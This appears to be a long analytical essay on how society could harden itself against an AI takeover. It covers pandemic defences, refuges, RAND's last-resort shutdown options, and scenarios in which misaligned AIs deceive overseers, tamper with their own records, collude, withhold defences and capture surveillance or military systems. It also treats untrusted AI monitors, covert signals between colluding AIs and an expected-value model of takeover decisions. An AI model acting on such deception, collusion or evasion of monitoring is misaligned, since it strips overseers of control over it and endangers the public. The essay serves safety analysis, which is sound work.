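Buterin says that his measures would stop even measles from spreading. Measles has a reproduction number of about 12 to 18, meaning that one case infects that many other people in a population without immunity. If the number is 18, cleaner air would cut it to 4.5, quick detection would then cut it to 1.5, and stronger immunity would cut it to 1. This 18-fold reduction would bring the reproduction number of measles to between 0.67 and 1, just about low enough to stop it from spreading. With a 10-fold reduction, the bottom of Buterin's range, the number would be between 1.2 and 1.8, and measles would still spread.

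Multiplying the factors assumes that each measure removes the same share of whatever infections the others leave. This may be too optimistic. A filter in the corner does little for two people who share a bed, and a positive test in the morning comes too late for them. If a tenth of all infections happened in ways that none of the three measures touched, the share remaining would be

0.1 + 0.9/18 = 0.15,

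which is less than a sevenfold reduction. A disease with a reproduction number of 18 would then have one of 2.7 and would spread about as fast as many ordinary epidemics.

Uneven uptake causes a similar problem. People who refuse tests may also refuse filters, and if they mix mainly with each other, the disease could spread among them almost as before. But the measures could also make each other more effective, because a disease that spreads slowly gives health authorities longer to find each case. Buterin offers his factors as rough figures and thinks much better ones are possible, so the total of 18 is best read as an illustration of how moderate measures combine.

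Bringing the number below 1 also does not make an attack harmless. A natural outbreak usually starts with a few cases, but an attacker can infect many people at the outset. If N people are infected first and the reproduction number R is below 1, the total is

N + NR + NR² + … = N/(1 − R).

| Reproduction number | Total from one initial infection | Total from one million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 million |
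| 0.9 | 10 | 10 million |
| 0.95 | 20 | 20 million |
| 0.99 | 100 | 100 million |

With a reproduction number of 0.9, a million initial infections eventually become about ten million. If the disease always killed, those ten million people would die, but more than 99.8% of humanity would survive. Without the defences, the same disease would have a reproduction number of about 16, and a single unnoticed case could lead to nearly everyone being infected. With the defences, the attacker would have to infect 8 million people directly to reach 1% of the world's population, about 80 million.

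Buterin acknowledges that his argument does not cover two threats. One is mirror life, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things, which immune systems might fail to recognise. The other is mosquito-sized killer drones, which *AI 2027* projects for 2029. He argues that neither would let an AI win as suddenly and cleanly as the pathogens in the scenario, and that it is easier to see how to defend against them. However, he does not work out these defences as he does for airborne disease.

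Mirror life might be what RAND's *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense* calls a "saturating" pathogen, one that multiplies in the environment and threatens animals and plants as well as people. The paper compares saturating pathogens with "fast" ones, which spread rapidly from person to person, and "silent" ones, which spread widely before anyone has symptoms. It recommends larger stockpiles of respirators and air cleaners for both fast and silent pathogens, and for silent ones also a detection network that doesn't depend on knowing the pathogen in advance. A saturating pathogen might require sealed safe zones where people could live for a long time, and these need much more research.

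The RAND researchers would first protect the people who keep hospitals, transport, water and energy running, because other services would fail without them. Respirators for these workers are cheap. *The four pillars*, a proposal for defending against catastrophic pathogens, estimates that a disposable N95 mask costs 50 cents to a dollar and has a degree of protection of about 10 to 100. A reusable half-face respirator costs $20 to $80 and has a degree of protection of about 100 to more than 1,000. Giving reusable respirators to a million essential workers would therefore cost $20 million to $80 million. These respirators also need no electricity or network connection, so an AI cannot switch them off remotely.

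Much of Buterin's system, by contrast, needs people to run it, and he names three preconditions. The authorities in charge of physical security must be local and not all controlled by the AI. The AI must not be able to hack every country's or city's defences at once. It also must not control information so thoroughly that nobody wants to make the effort to defend themselves. In the Race ending, the AI has the government's trust long before it releases any pathogen, so at least the first precondition looks very doubtful by then.

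### Killing some people to control the rest

Humanity could survive an attack by an AI and still lose control of its future. Barten gives the example of an AI that kills 1% of the world's population and frightens the rest into submission. Such an attack would kill about 80 million people, roughly as many as died in the Second World War, but humanity would be far from extinction.

The Existential Risk Observatory makes the same objection to RAND's extinction report. Conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. The Netherlands surrendered in May 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, about 0.013% of the country's population. The same share of today's world population would be about a million people, a tenth of the number infected in the example with a reproduction number of 0.9. Disease defences could therefore rule out extinction and still let an AI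 do enough damage to force a surrender.

But whether people surrender depends on more than the number of dead. German bombing killed more than 40,000 civilians in Britain during the Blitz of 1940–41, a much larger share of the population than in the Netherlands, and Britain did not surrender. The Dutch had German troops on their soil and expected Germany to destroy more cities, while the sea separated Britain from the German army. To force a surrender, an AI that killed millions would also have to convince people that it could do so again and that they could not stop it.

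The most useful defences against extinction therefore differ from those against coercion. Humanity's dispersal is a great protection against extinction, because an attacker has to reach everyone. But an attacker who wants to coerce people can choose the easiest targets, and survivors on a remote island don't help the governments under threat. Cleaner air blocks only one of the many kinds of attack that Barten lists. Few of the others could kill 80 million people, but if the Dutch example is any guide, a much smaller attack might be enough to coerce people.

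Losing control also affects the chances of survival. The Observatory argues that an AI in control could cause extinction later, by any method and over any period. For example, it could order some people to make weapons without telling them the purpose. A reader of the Observatory's reply objected that this moves the goalposts, because RAND had deliberately studied only methods of killing everyone. That is a fair defence of the report, which does not conclude that takeover would be hard. But this limited scope also means that the report should not be used as evidence that people would stay in control.

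Buterin thinks protection doesn't have to be complete, because a high chance that its attack would partly fail might deter an AI from attacking. If it attacked anyway, the survivors would need a way to recover.

### Three layers and a refuge

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, divide protection into three layers. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting. Response keeps it from becoming global. Resilience, in their narrow sense, keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone or preventing a long-term recovery. The probability of extinction from a given risk is then

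p = c × g × e,

where c is the chance of a catastrophe, g is the chance that it becomes global if it starts, and e is the chance that it leads to extinction if it becomes global.

If c is 10%, g is 50% and e is 2%, the risk of extinction is 0.1%. Halving any one of these probabilities also halves the risk, so it makes sense to spend money wherever halving is cheapest. Cheap improvements eventually run out in each layer, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that a large enough budget should usually cover all three layers. They make an exception for probabilities close to 100%, which are often very hard to halve. A large asteroid strike, for example, would be a global catastrophe almost at once, so they would spend on deflecting the asteroid and on securing food for after a strike.

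They class an AI that wipes out humanity to prevent interference as an "agency risk", in which something deliberately tries to reach everyone. Unlike an asteroid, an AI could look for survivors' food stores, anticipate their plans and act against them, which pushes e upwards. If e were 90% instead of 2%, the total risk in the example would be 4.5%. By the rule of halving, much of the money should then go to the earlier layers, which include prevention at source.

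For loss of control, the last factor must instead be k, the chance that people cannot regain control after a global catastrophe. A well-hidden colony might halve e and leave k almost unchanged, since a few thousand people with seeds and hand tools could continue the species but could hardly retake the world from a superintelligence.

Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015), in *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, argue that isolated refuges could keep some people alive through many kinds of catastrophe and let them rebuild. Beckstead (2015), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, is more doubtful, arguing that a refuge is distinctively valuable only if a global catastrophe happens, the people inside survive it, and they can help civilisation recover in a way nobody outside could.

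Those conditions rarely hold at the same time, partly because the world already has places that serve as refuges. Switzerland has around 300,000 communal bunkers. An American nuclear submarine can stay under water for over 90 days with a crew of more than 100. More than 100 largely uncontacted peoples live without modern infrastructure. A refuge wouldn't matter in a disaster as small as an earthquake, and after a supervolcanic eruption it would hold only a tiny share of the world's food. Beckstead sees more promise in isolating part of the population, or in keeping people with the right skills and supplies together so that they can cooperate after a collapse.

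Beckstead puts runaway AI in the "overkill" category, along with alien invasion, because such a powerful hostile force would probably have little trouble destroying any survivors. This reasoning fits an overwhelming takeover, but it fits less well if the AI still depends on a power grid that people maintain. An AI that killed most of humanity too early might lose its electricity and spare parts, and the people in a refuge could then outlast it. A refuge is therefore worth much less if the AI meets RAND's requirement of operating without human maintainers, and its value falls as the AI gets more robots to do their work.

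### Trying to switch the AI off

Outlasting an AI would take a long time, and people might also try to remove it directly. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three last-resort methods for doing this. It assumes that a rogue AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and threatens an imminent catastrophe. It considers only methods that have global reach and that the United States could conceivably use quickly and without help from other countries.

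The most drastic is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth. Each explosion produces an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that drives high voltages through wires and may destroy the electronics attached to them. Vermeer estimates that a strong pulse would cover only about 100,000 square kilometres, so it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the mainland United States. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150:

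(150 million km² × 10%) / 100,000 km² = 150.

The effect on the AI would be very uncertain. A windowless building with metal walls weakens the pulse about tenfold, and large data centres may well give similar protection. The pulse would probably do more damage to power lines, which might cut off the AI's electricity but would do the same to hospitals. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate.

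A second option is to shut down the internet, which would stop the AI from copying itself further and prevent its copies from coordinating. The internet has no single off switch. One approach is to take over the large networks that route data, but many of them are outside the United States. Disabling the 13 root servers behind the system that turns website names into numerical addresses looks more manageable, because nine of the twelve organisations that run them are based in the United States. However, most lookups would fail only after about a day, because other machines keep copies of the addresses. A capable AI could also use the numerical addresses directly, since the names exist mainly for people's convenience.

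Cutting the physical connections would be more thorough. More than 600 undersea cables are in use or planned, and networks meet at over 1,000 exchange points. Disabling the busiest 10 to 20 exchange points and some important groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, but data could still travel over satellites and private lines. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would then have to find and remove its copies without using the internet to coordinate.

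The remaining option is specialised AI that competes with the rogue AI for computing power or hunts it down. Vermeer considers this more likely to work than the other options, but it is still highly speculative. It also depends on defenders controlling an AI strong enough for the job.

Vermeer concludes that none of the existing methods is likely to be reliable, that governments should plan together before a crisis, and that preventing a crisis matters most. The study leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a group of data centres. Vermeer thinks these would probably be better than nuclear explosions when people can identify the targets.

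Hardening could make some of these responses less harmful. Vermeer warns that shutting down the internet without preparation would do massive economic harm, because hospitals, banks, traffic control and power stations all rely on it. A hospital that can treat patients for two weeks using paper forms and offline records gives a government more freedom to order a shutdown. Offline backups could therefore help people keep control by making a shutdown a usable defence, even though they don't affect the AI itself.

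This benefit depends partly on how quickly people detect the danger and respond. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, warn that containment may fail if an AI gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the danger. They also found no clear thresholds for triggering an emergency response. If a government spends three weeks deciding whether there is an emergency, its hospitals may exhaust their reserves before it acts.

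### Who would use the backups

Restoring a backup takes a clean computer, electricity, and people who still run the hospital. These might be hard to find after a failed takeover attempt that damaged power and communications around the world, but well-kept backups could be far more valuable then than in an ordinary year. If the takeover succeeded, the hospital could restore its records only if the AI allowed it.

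The AI may have backups too. Vermeer points out that it might use them to recover after an electromagnetic pulse, in which case people would have crippled the equipment they needed to fight it. Any organisation that relies on AI faces a smaller version of this danger. If a hospital makes a complete copy of its systems while an untrustworthy AI is running its pharmacy, restoring the copy may restore the AI as well. Keeping patient records separate from the software that uses them would avoid this, provided the staff can still run the pharmacy themselves.

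Whoever is in charge can also use the systems that hardening preserves. The Netherlands had excellent population registers in 1940, and the German occupiers used them to find Jews for deportation. Stockpiles of food or medicine could strengthen an AI that controlled their distribution, because people who depended on them would find it harder to disobey.

The Dutch regained their independence in 1945 because Allied armies came from outside the occupied territory. A global takeover would leave no territory outside its control, so any independent group would have to exist beforehand and stay independent throughout. That is harder to arrange than simple precautions such as not storing plans for a power cut on computers, which Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise. Buterin notes that some countries run their police through a strong national command while others leave policing to local forces, and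 warns that governments could all come to depend on a single technology company. He would prefer them to use a mix of open-source and locally developed systems, so that an AI that captured one authority would not automatically control the rest.

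## Whether defenders would have AI they can trust

Buterin's defences assume that at least some powerful AI will be on the defenders' side. A town that runs its own police force and buys software from several suppliers would still be in trouble if every advanced AI it could use were working for the attacker. In *My response to AI 2027*, he objects that only the leading AI's technology advances in the Race ending, even though the scenario itself expects cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the world's strongest AI can cover fields with factories and solar panels by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to fit sensors, lamps and filters in people's buildings by then.

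Buterin thinks one of his three preconditions, local control of physical security, could go either way, depending on what governments choose in the next few years. Many pessimists think the other two, defences that the AI cannot hack all at once and a public still willing to defend itself, are out of reach. Buterin disagrees about hacking because he expects secure code to win in the end. To counter persuasion, he proposes AI that runs on people's own devices and is explicitly loyal to them, so that a person facing a superhuman persuader would have help from an analyser only slightly less capable than the persuader. He admits that getting such a tool to everyone would be very difficult in the time *AI 2027* allows, but equipping the politicians, civil servants and company staff who make the key decisions may be enough.

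### Looking for an ally among the leading AIs

Kokotajlo posted a copy of the essay on the online forum LessWrong and answered it in the comments. He imagines that during 2028 the leading companies and their AIs buy, join or crush their competitors. Wonderful technologies appear, but nearly all of them come from AIs that belong to OpenBrain and its Chinese rival and are working towards misaligned goals. The second-strongest AI is misaligned too, and nobody in the Race ending learns in time how to make AI that is loyal to its user.

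Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, replied that learning to evaluate an AI's alignment matters more than being able to build an aligned AI. A reliable test could reveal that the leading AI was misaligned even if no rival existed, so that AI would have to stop people from discovering one. Lifland thinks a superintelligence could probably do this, but a system only somewhat smarter than people might find it hard.

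Kokotajlo would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of each other while AI was rapidly improving itself. But at least one of them would need an aligned AI, and he expects the extra work of alignment to set a company back by more than three months. If so, a company with an aligned AI would probably have fallen behind the others.

Suppose each of three companies has a 30% chance of aligning its AI. If their chances are independent, there is about a 66% chance (1 − 0.7³) that at least one succeeds. Demski doubts that they would be independent, because even hundreds of companies would train their AIs with similar methods and data. If the companies all succeed or fail together, the chance stays at 30%. In the independent case, there is also a 97% chance (1 − 0.3³) that at least one company builds a misaligned AI. More companies would make it more likely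 that defenders have an aligned AI, but the defenders would almost certainly face a misaligned one too.

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, the later scenario from AI Futures Project, explores this mixed case. A company called Elaris Labs builds Elara-3, which is largely aligned, while OpenBrain's Agent-4 is not. The US government orders each AI to test the other. In a week they run hundreds of tests that would have taken human researchers months to devise. But Agent-4 has already removed the clearest evidence from its own records, and it draws attention to whatever looks most suspicious in Elara-3's records. Human scientists find the results ambiguous.

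The White House decides that Agent-4 is more likely than not to be misaligned and shuts it down. Chinese experts review the published results with help from their own leading AI, Deep-1, which is secretly cooperating with Agent-4. They lean towards thinking that Agent-4 is, if anything, the better aligned of the two. In this story, people need a trustworthy AI partly to help them judge whether other AIs can be trusted.

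The scenario gives an aligned AI two advantages. It tells the truth, which is easier to keep consistent than a lie, and people who recognise this can help it. But a misaligned AI can break laws, act without permission and attack wherever attack is easier than defence. In the story, the US government sells most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris Labs, and the aligned AI, Elara-3, recovers the lead. This is a single invented story, and its author is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team, so we can't infer from it how often the aligned side would recover.

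### Defences that never get built

Demski warned that if the defenders' only advanced AI is misaligned, it might withhold the defences that would stop it. Tom Davidson, who studies how quickly AI might advance, pointed out in the LessWrong comments that withholding them would be risky for the AI. People might notice that it had missed an idea it should have had and retrain it, which might remove its misalignment.

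Kokotajlo thinks a misaligned AI could fairly easily get away with leaving out, or doing badly, only the defensive projects that would obstruct a takeover, while running plenty of other impressive ones. He compares this to OpenAI. In his view, if its leaders cared a lot about preventing concentrations of power, the company would be developing better forms of corporate governance and lobbying to make them compulsory. He says it isn't doing this, and that hardly anyone treats that as proof of bad intentions, because people don't agree that it obviously should.

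Davidson suggested a way for OpenBrain's employees to check whether their AI is holding back good ideas for defense. They ask it for the 50 most promising defensive projects, while human experts draw up their own 50 without seeing the AI's. If a great idea appears only on the human list, that is some evidence that the AI is holding back, and the employees can then train it not to. Davidson doubted that OpenBrain would go to this much trouble and was unsure how much the check would help.

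The check can't catch an AI that lists every idea the experts had but withholds a better one that none of them thought of. It would still force the AI to offer defences about as good as the best human proposals, which is useful if those proposals would work.

Lukas Finnveden, who has written about making deals with AIs, questioned the comparison with OpenAI. He argued that a few charities would have little influence on the company, but the US government and most of civil society acting together would have a lot. He thought employees who all wanted these defences would have that kind of strong influence over their AI. Kokotajlo agreed, for a company whose staff all supported the defences and distrusted the AI, but he had been imagining one where the leaders trusted it and only a few people below them were worried. Their main disagreement was therefore about how suspicious the leaders would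 be.

An AI could also supply a flawed defence. Another commenter, Viliam, imagined an AI that invents a deadly virus and then produces filters that stop every virus except that one. This would be harder to do with respirator filters, because laboratories test them with harmless salt particles, and a filter that catches those will also catch virus-carrying particles of the same size, whoever designed it. It would be easier with a vaccine or a diagnostic test, which is made for particular germs, so a gap in what it covers could easily go unnoticed until the attack. People who don't trust the designer should therefore prefer simple defences that they can test without knowing what the attack will be.

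### Whether one misaligned AI would help against another

Finnveden expects several misaligned AIs to cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils, rather than obstruct each other as defenders might hope. In the AI Futures Project scenario, Agent-4 and Deep-1 do this by combining hundreds of thousands of their copies into one organisation, in which neither can seize power without the other.

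A commenter called GideonF suggested that people could offer an AI more than its fellow AIs would. If three AIs planned to take over together and split the future's resources equally, one of them might prefer to help humanity defeat the other two in return for, say, 80%. Thane Ruthenis replied that people could neither verify nor enforce such a bargain, so the AI would betray them as soon as it no longer needed them. Ruthenis expected the AI to build deliberate flaws into any tools it gave people for checking that it was keeping its word. Even if a tool came with a mathematical proof, the AI might exploit bugs in the program that checked the proof, or people's misunderstanding of what it had proved.

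Proof checkers sometimes have bugs. Lean (2026), the project behind a widely used proof checker, reported one in July 2026 that let a malicious program get any theorem accepted, even a false one. An independently written checker had a different bug instead, and Ramana Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both. A few days earlier, the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped someone find another bug, but according to Lean (2026), that bug did not affect the recommended way of checking proofs that may have been written to deceive.

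The developers fixed both of Lean's bugs. Lean's overview (2026) describes a broader safeguard, in which anyone can write an independent checker and submit it for comparison with the others. If two checkers disagree about a proof, at least one has a bug, which people can then look for. A superintelligence might find a proof that every checker wrongly accepted, but each additional checker makes this harder. Ruthenis is right that a proof from a hostile AI deserves suspicion, but he has not shown that every tool such an AI supplied would fail. Bankless (2026) reported in May that Buterin still expected AI-assisted formal verification to help defenders.

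Davidson thought people might be better than AIs at making believable promises, because they can use laws and courts that they intend to keep. An AI that is lying and breaking the law to gain power gives its partners little reason to trust it. Davidson compared this to revolutions, whose victors often turn on each other. A single AI could also expose the others by informing on them.

Finnveden supports trying to make deals with AIs but doesn't expect them to prevent a takeover reliably. The AIs could make sure they each kept some bargaining power after a takeover, so they wouldn't have to rely on each other's promises. People might fail to make a good enough offer even if one would save them. And if two superhuman AIs accused each other of plotting, people probably couldn't tell which was right once the AIs were capable enough. Davidson hoped for simpler evidence, such as a record of an AI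 trying to copy itself out of the company, but agreed that a careful AI might choose a plan too complicated for another AI to expose.

The main difficulty in bargaining with an AI is enforcement. People can rely more on an AI's promise while they can still cut off its electricity or take back what they gave it. A bargain therefore works best alongside other defences and is a poor substitute for them.

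### Help from weaker systems

Carlsmith considers the hypothesis that only another superintelligent agent can stop a superintelligent agent from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. If this is true, people need superintelligent guards, but those guards could join forces with the AI they are guarding and take over. Carlsmith finds the hypothesis worryingly plausible but not obviously true. Several weaker systems working together might stop such an agent, as might tools that don't pursue goals of their own, and some defences may be much easier to build than to defeat.

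Carlsmith's *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* distinguishes between trusted and untrusted labour. Trusted labour comes from people, or from AIs that people can safely assume aren't plotting against them, such as a very weak model like GPT-4. An AI is untrusted if people can't make that assumption, even if it has never done anything wrong.

Carlsmith thinks defending against a superintelligence will probably take superhuman work, but people might be able to build up to it from trusted labour. For example, they could use a trusted AI to check the work of a slightly stronger one and, if the stronger one proves trustworthy, use it to help check the next. They could also run many copies of a trusted AI at once. This is easier if recognising an attack takes less ability than inventing one, as Carlsmith expects. But one wrongly trusted AI could corrupt every later step.

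If trusted AIs aren't good enough, people might have to use an untrusted AI as a guard. They could test it by planting fake attacks among the real work and seeing whether it reports them. An AI doing ordinary work is hard to catch if it misbehaves only once in a million tasks. A guard trying to help an attacker is easier to catch, because it has to stay silent whenever a real attack comes. If it can't tell real attacks from fake ones and ignores half of them, the chance that it reports ten out of ten planted attacks is only about 0.1% (0.5¹⁰).

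However, a superintelligence might tell the difference, or signal to the guard that an attack is real. Carlsmith calls the use of untrusted guards "an extremely dicey game". The danger is smaller when the AIs do scattered jobs. For instance, he thinks it may be unrealistic to expect an AI patching software at a biology laboratory in Indonesia to conspire directly with a superintelligence on OpenAI's servers.

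In *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith describes a "sweet spot", a period when AI can radically improve people's defences but can't yet disempower humanity. During this period, AI could secure software, develop rapid tests for new diseases and help people recognise manipulation. Each improvement might also lengthen the period, because a better-defended world can safely use somewhat stronger AI.

The sweet spot may not exist, since an AI able to do all this might already be able to take over. Even if it does, it may be too short, or people may fail to get useful work out of the AI while it lasts. MIRI's leaders were more pessimistic in early 2024. As Carlsmith understands their view, people would first have to enhance human intelligence, because neither AI nor unenhanced humans could be relied on to solve alignment. Carlsmith thinks it would be extremely foolish to give up on AI's help at this stage,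 but accepts that people may also need to slow AI development to have enough time to use that help.

### Arriving in time

Using a weaker AI that people trust means lagging behind the strongest one. Kokotajlo thinks a six-month lag would probably be too long. Davidson replied that installing physical equipment across a country takes years, and that a takeover would also need years of building, so a six-month lag seemed fine.

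Both could be right, depending on how long the attacker needs. Let L be the defenders' lag, meaning how many months after the attacker they get AI good enough to design the defences. Let D be the time they need to build and install those defences, and P the time the attacker needs to prepare its attack after getting AI of that standard. The defences arrive in time if

L + D ≤ P.

If the lag is 6 months and deployment takes 12, the defenders are ready after 18 months. That is 6 months early if the attacker needs 24 months, but 6 months late if it needs only 12.

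Preparing before the crisis shortens the deployment time. A city can put in ducts, fans and wiring, train installers and settle who pays before anyone has designed the filter. If this saves B months of later work, the condition becomes L + D − B ≤ P. With the same lag and deployment time, B must be at least 18 − P.

| Attacker's preparation time | How much of the 12 months' deployment must happen beforehand |
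|---|---|
| 24 months | None |
| 12 months | 6 months' worth |
| 8 months | 10 months' worth |
| 6 months | All of it |
| 3 months | Even all of it would be too little |

In the last row, the attack comes before the defenders have an AI that can design the new defences. The only measures that could be ready are those that don't need such an AI, such as stored respirators and manual controls for a power station. The lag for these is zero, and people can start on them now.

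The Race ending leaves about 30 months between the loss of control and the pathogens, so defences that took 18 months would be ready a year early, if people could still decide to build them. But Agent-5 needs only a few months to win the trust of senior officials. A tool to help officials resist persuasion might take only days to install, but a six-month lag would make it too late. Davidson's point about slow construction holds for an AI that needs factories and robots, so it doesn't cover one that only has to win officials' trust.

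Poor defences could also fail even if they were ready in time. Kokotajlo fears that the stronger AI would think of a strategy its weaker rival had missed, or sabotage the rival's work. In the AI 2027 scenario, a company six months behind OpenBrain in December 2027 would have roughly the AI that OpenBrain had in June, before Agent-4 existed.

In the later scenario from AI Futures Project, countries agree to limit AI development before they have enough of the special chips needed to enforce the limits. Manufacturing enough of them takes nearly a year. For the first few months, governments have to shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power, and the economy is in disarray. According to the author, even these emergency measures work only because people had invested in them beforehand.

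### Defences that a hostile AI could capture

Preparing early can do harm if it creates something a hostile AI could take over. Buterin prefers defences that "armor the sheep", making everyone harder to hurt, to ones that "hunt down all the wolves". Hunting requires some authority to watch everyone and stop any threat, and a powerful AI could capture such a system and use it to attack. Buterin similarly worries about relying entirely on one leading AI, since people would have no countermeasures left if it turned out to be misaligned.

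Kokotajlo agrees that it is a mistake to treat a single dominant AI as the only way forward, but thinks some threats do have to be hunted down. Societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because giving everyone body armour wouldn't be feasible. He puts superintelligence in this group and wants countries to regulate its development together, which he thinks could work even if attack is generally easier than defence.

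The AI Futures Project scenario describes how governments might give an AI control of their defences. An AI called Agent-4 spreads copies of itself around the world and secretly helps hackers, terrorists and other criminals. Some governments then put Agent-4 in charge of cyberdefence and law enforcement, and crime falls sharply. As international tension grows, many also let it choose targets for drones and missiles. Each government has a reason to accept the help, but accepting it makes the government easier to overthrow.

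Hackers have already exploited the trust people place in software updates. In 2020, investigators discovered that hackers had hidden malicious code in updates to network-management software from the American company SolarWinds. Up to 18,000 customers installed the code, many because prompt updating is good security practice. An AI that controlled an automatic patching service could spread malicious code in the same way on a larger scale.

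| Measure | Use to defenders | If a hostile AI controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Respirators stored locally | Protect essential workers in an epidemic | It has nothing to command, though it could disrupt new deliveries |
| Automatic patching | Closes flaws quickly | It can put new flaws in many systems at once |
| National surveillance | May reveal secret AI projects or laboratories | It can find the people who are organising against it |
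| AI-run police or armed forces | React faster than people can | It has weapons and no soldiers who might refuse orders |

A rough calculation shows how much the risk of capture matters. Suppose a surveillance system lowers the chance of takeover by 10 percentage points while people control it, but raises it by 30 points if a hostile AI captures it. If k is the probability of capture, the system helps on balance only if

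10(1 − k) > 30k,

which means that k must be below 25%. A store of respirators has no such limit, because capturing it gives the AI almost nothing. Capture is also most likely when the AI is strongest, so a surveillance system could work well for years against human criminals and fail in the crisis for which people had built it.

Splitting control among several authorities, as Buterin prefers, may leave each of them weak. Kokotajlo points out that even if France's power grid and networks could resist superintelligent hacking, France would still have to defeat an army of robots made in the United States and China. Finnveden suggested dividing control within the armed forces, with AI from different companies running different units. But the AIs might all be misaligned and work together. Kokotajlo expects the United States to reject this division because it would slow the country down in its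 race with China, and because leaders would already have decided that their AI was safe.

Verification systems for international agreements also need protection. In the AI Futures Project scenario, countries accept a new AI called Consensus-1 to enforce their limits on AI development. Agent-4 and its partners designed it to also enforce a secret agreement that gives three-quarters of space to the misaligned AIs. Carlsmith lists better monitoring and enforcement among the ways AI could make AI development safer, but calls the use of AI in the armed forces to enforce the rules one of the scariest of these. Inspectors from several countries could check a seal on a data centre by hand. The seal would enforce less than Consensus-1 could, but it would not put an AI in command of anything.

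## How imperfect defences could change what an AI attempts

A defence that an AI could beat may still protect people if the AI would rather not take the risk. Buterin and Carlsmith both make this argument. Bicycle locks work in a similar way. A thief with the right tool can cut through almost any lock, but many thieves will leave the bicycle alone if cutting takes five noisy minutes.

### When an attempt is worth making

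*A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (Carlsmith, 2024) examines these incentives. Its analysis applies to an AI that can make plans and stick to them, and that cares about results far enough ahead for a takeover to help achieve them. An AI that only wants to finish a coding task in the next ten minutes has no time to seize power first.

In a later version, Carlsmith describes an employee who could hack her company's payment system. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with about $10 million, but she would then have to move abroad under a false name. Her decision depends on five factors, each with a counterpart for an AI.

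| | The employee | An AI considering takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | About 50% | How likely it thinks its best plan is to work |
| Value of success | $10 million, spent in hiding | What it could do with control of the future |
| Dislike of the means | Having to lie and steal | Having to deceive or harm people, if it minds |
| Dislike of failure | Arrest | Shutdown, retraining or losing people's trust |
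| Satisfaction with not trying | Keeping her job and her normal life | Carrying on with the work people give it |

Carlsmith assumes that the AI weighs its options roughly by expected value, so we can work out how good its chances have to be. Let S be the value it puts on success, after subtracting whatever it dislikes about the means. Let F be the value of a failed attempt, N the value of not trying, and p its estimate of its chance of success. It attempts a takeover if

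pS + (1 − p)F > N,

which, as long as it prefers success to failure, means that

p > (N − F)/(S − F).

Suppose the employee's values are S = 100, F = 0 and N = 60. Her threshold is 60%, so a 50% chance of success isn't good enough and she keeps her job. If she expects the company to dismiss her next month, N might drop to 20. That would lower her threshold to 20%, and a 50% chance would be worth taking.

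The same formula gives these thresholds for an AI:

| The AI's situation | S | F | N | Chance of success it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly content not to try | 100 | 0 | 60 | 60% |
| Fairly content, and strongly dislikes failure | 100 | −100 | 60 | 80% |
| Fairly content, and dislikes the means | 75 | 0 | 60 | 80% |
| Discontented | 100 | 0 | 20 | 20% |
| Expects shutdown or retraining anyway | 100 | 0 | 2 | 2% |

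If the AI dislikes the means so much that S falls below N, it won't try even if it is certain to succeed.

Hardening mainly lowers p, the AI's chance of success, but people can also raise the threshold p must reach before the AI attempts a takeover. Carlsmith calls changing what an AI is able to do "option control" and changing what it wants "motivation control". Societies use both against crime by making it hard to get away with and teaching children that it's wrong.

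People could also raise N by rewarding an AI for cooperating. Carlsmith points out that the reward has to improve cooperation more than it improves takeover. A 10-unit reward that the AI gets only if it cooperates would raise the fairly content AI's threshold from 60% to 70%. If the AI could keep the reward after taking over, S would also rise by 10, and the threshold would only reach 64% (70/110). Carlsmith is more hopeful about rewards for AIs whose wants are short-term or easy to satisfy than for those that always want more resources.

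Deterrence also depends on what the AI believes, because p is its own estimate. A secret defence may defeat an attack, but it can't discourage an AI that doesn't know about it. A visible defence can, though it also shows the AI what to plan around. Shops compromise by displaying their cameras without revealing how often anyone watches the screens. An AI that badly overrates its chances may attack anyway, but Carlsmith's framework assumes that the AI's estimate is reasonably accurate.

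### An AI with a lot to lose

Buterin thinks a high chance of even partial failure could deter an AI as powerful as Consensus-1 in the Race ending of *AI 2027*. Consensus-1 already runs the economy by the time it attacks, so it has little to gain from a takeover. If success is worth 100 to it (S), not attacking is worth 95 (N), and a failed attack would leave it with nothing (F = 0), it needs a 95% chance of success to justify attacking. A 6% risk of failure would therefore be enough to deter it.

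But a pandemic that killed only half of humanity would probably leave Consensus-1 in charge of the factories and the robots, which would make failure much less bad for it. With F = 90, the threshold drops to (95 − 90)/(100 − 90), or 50%. Air filters that kept many people alive would then deter it much less than Buterin hopes, unless the survivors could also threaten its position.

In this scenario, successful deterrence would save billions of lives, which is reason enough to want it. But people would have lost control years earlier, and deterrence would not restore it.

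### How much a unit of hardening changes

To see how hardening affects an AI's chance of success, suppose we can measure the AI's capability C and society's hardening H on the same scale, and that the chance depends only on the difference between them:

p = 1/(1 + e^−(C − H)).

This is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that is steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends. Many chess rating systems use the same curve to predict results. On the usual chess scale, one unit is about 174 rating points, so a lead of six units is roughly the gap between a world champion and a decent club player.

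| The AI's lead (C − H) | Chance of success | After one more unit of hardening | Reduction in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 99.8% | 99.3% | 0.4 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 88.1% | 7.2 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 50.0% | 23.1 |
| 0 | 50.0% | 26.9% | 23.1 |
| −3 | 4.7% | 1.8% | 2.9 |

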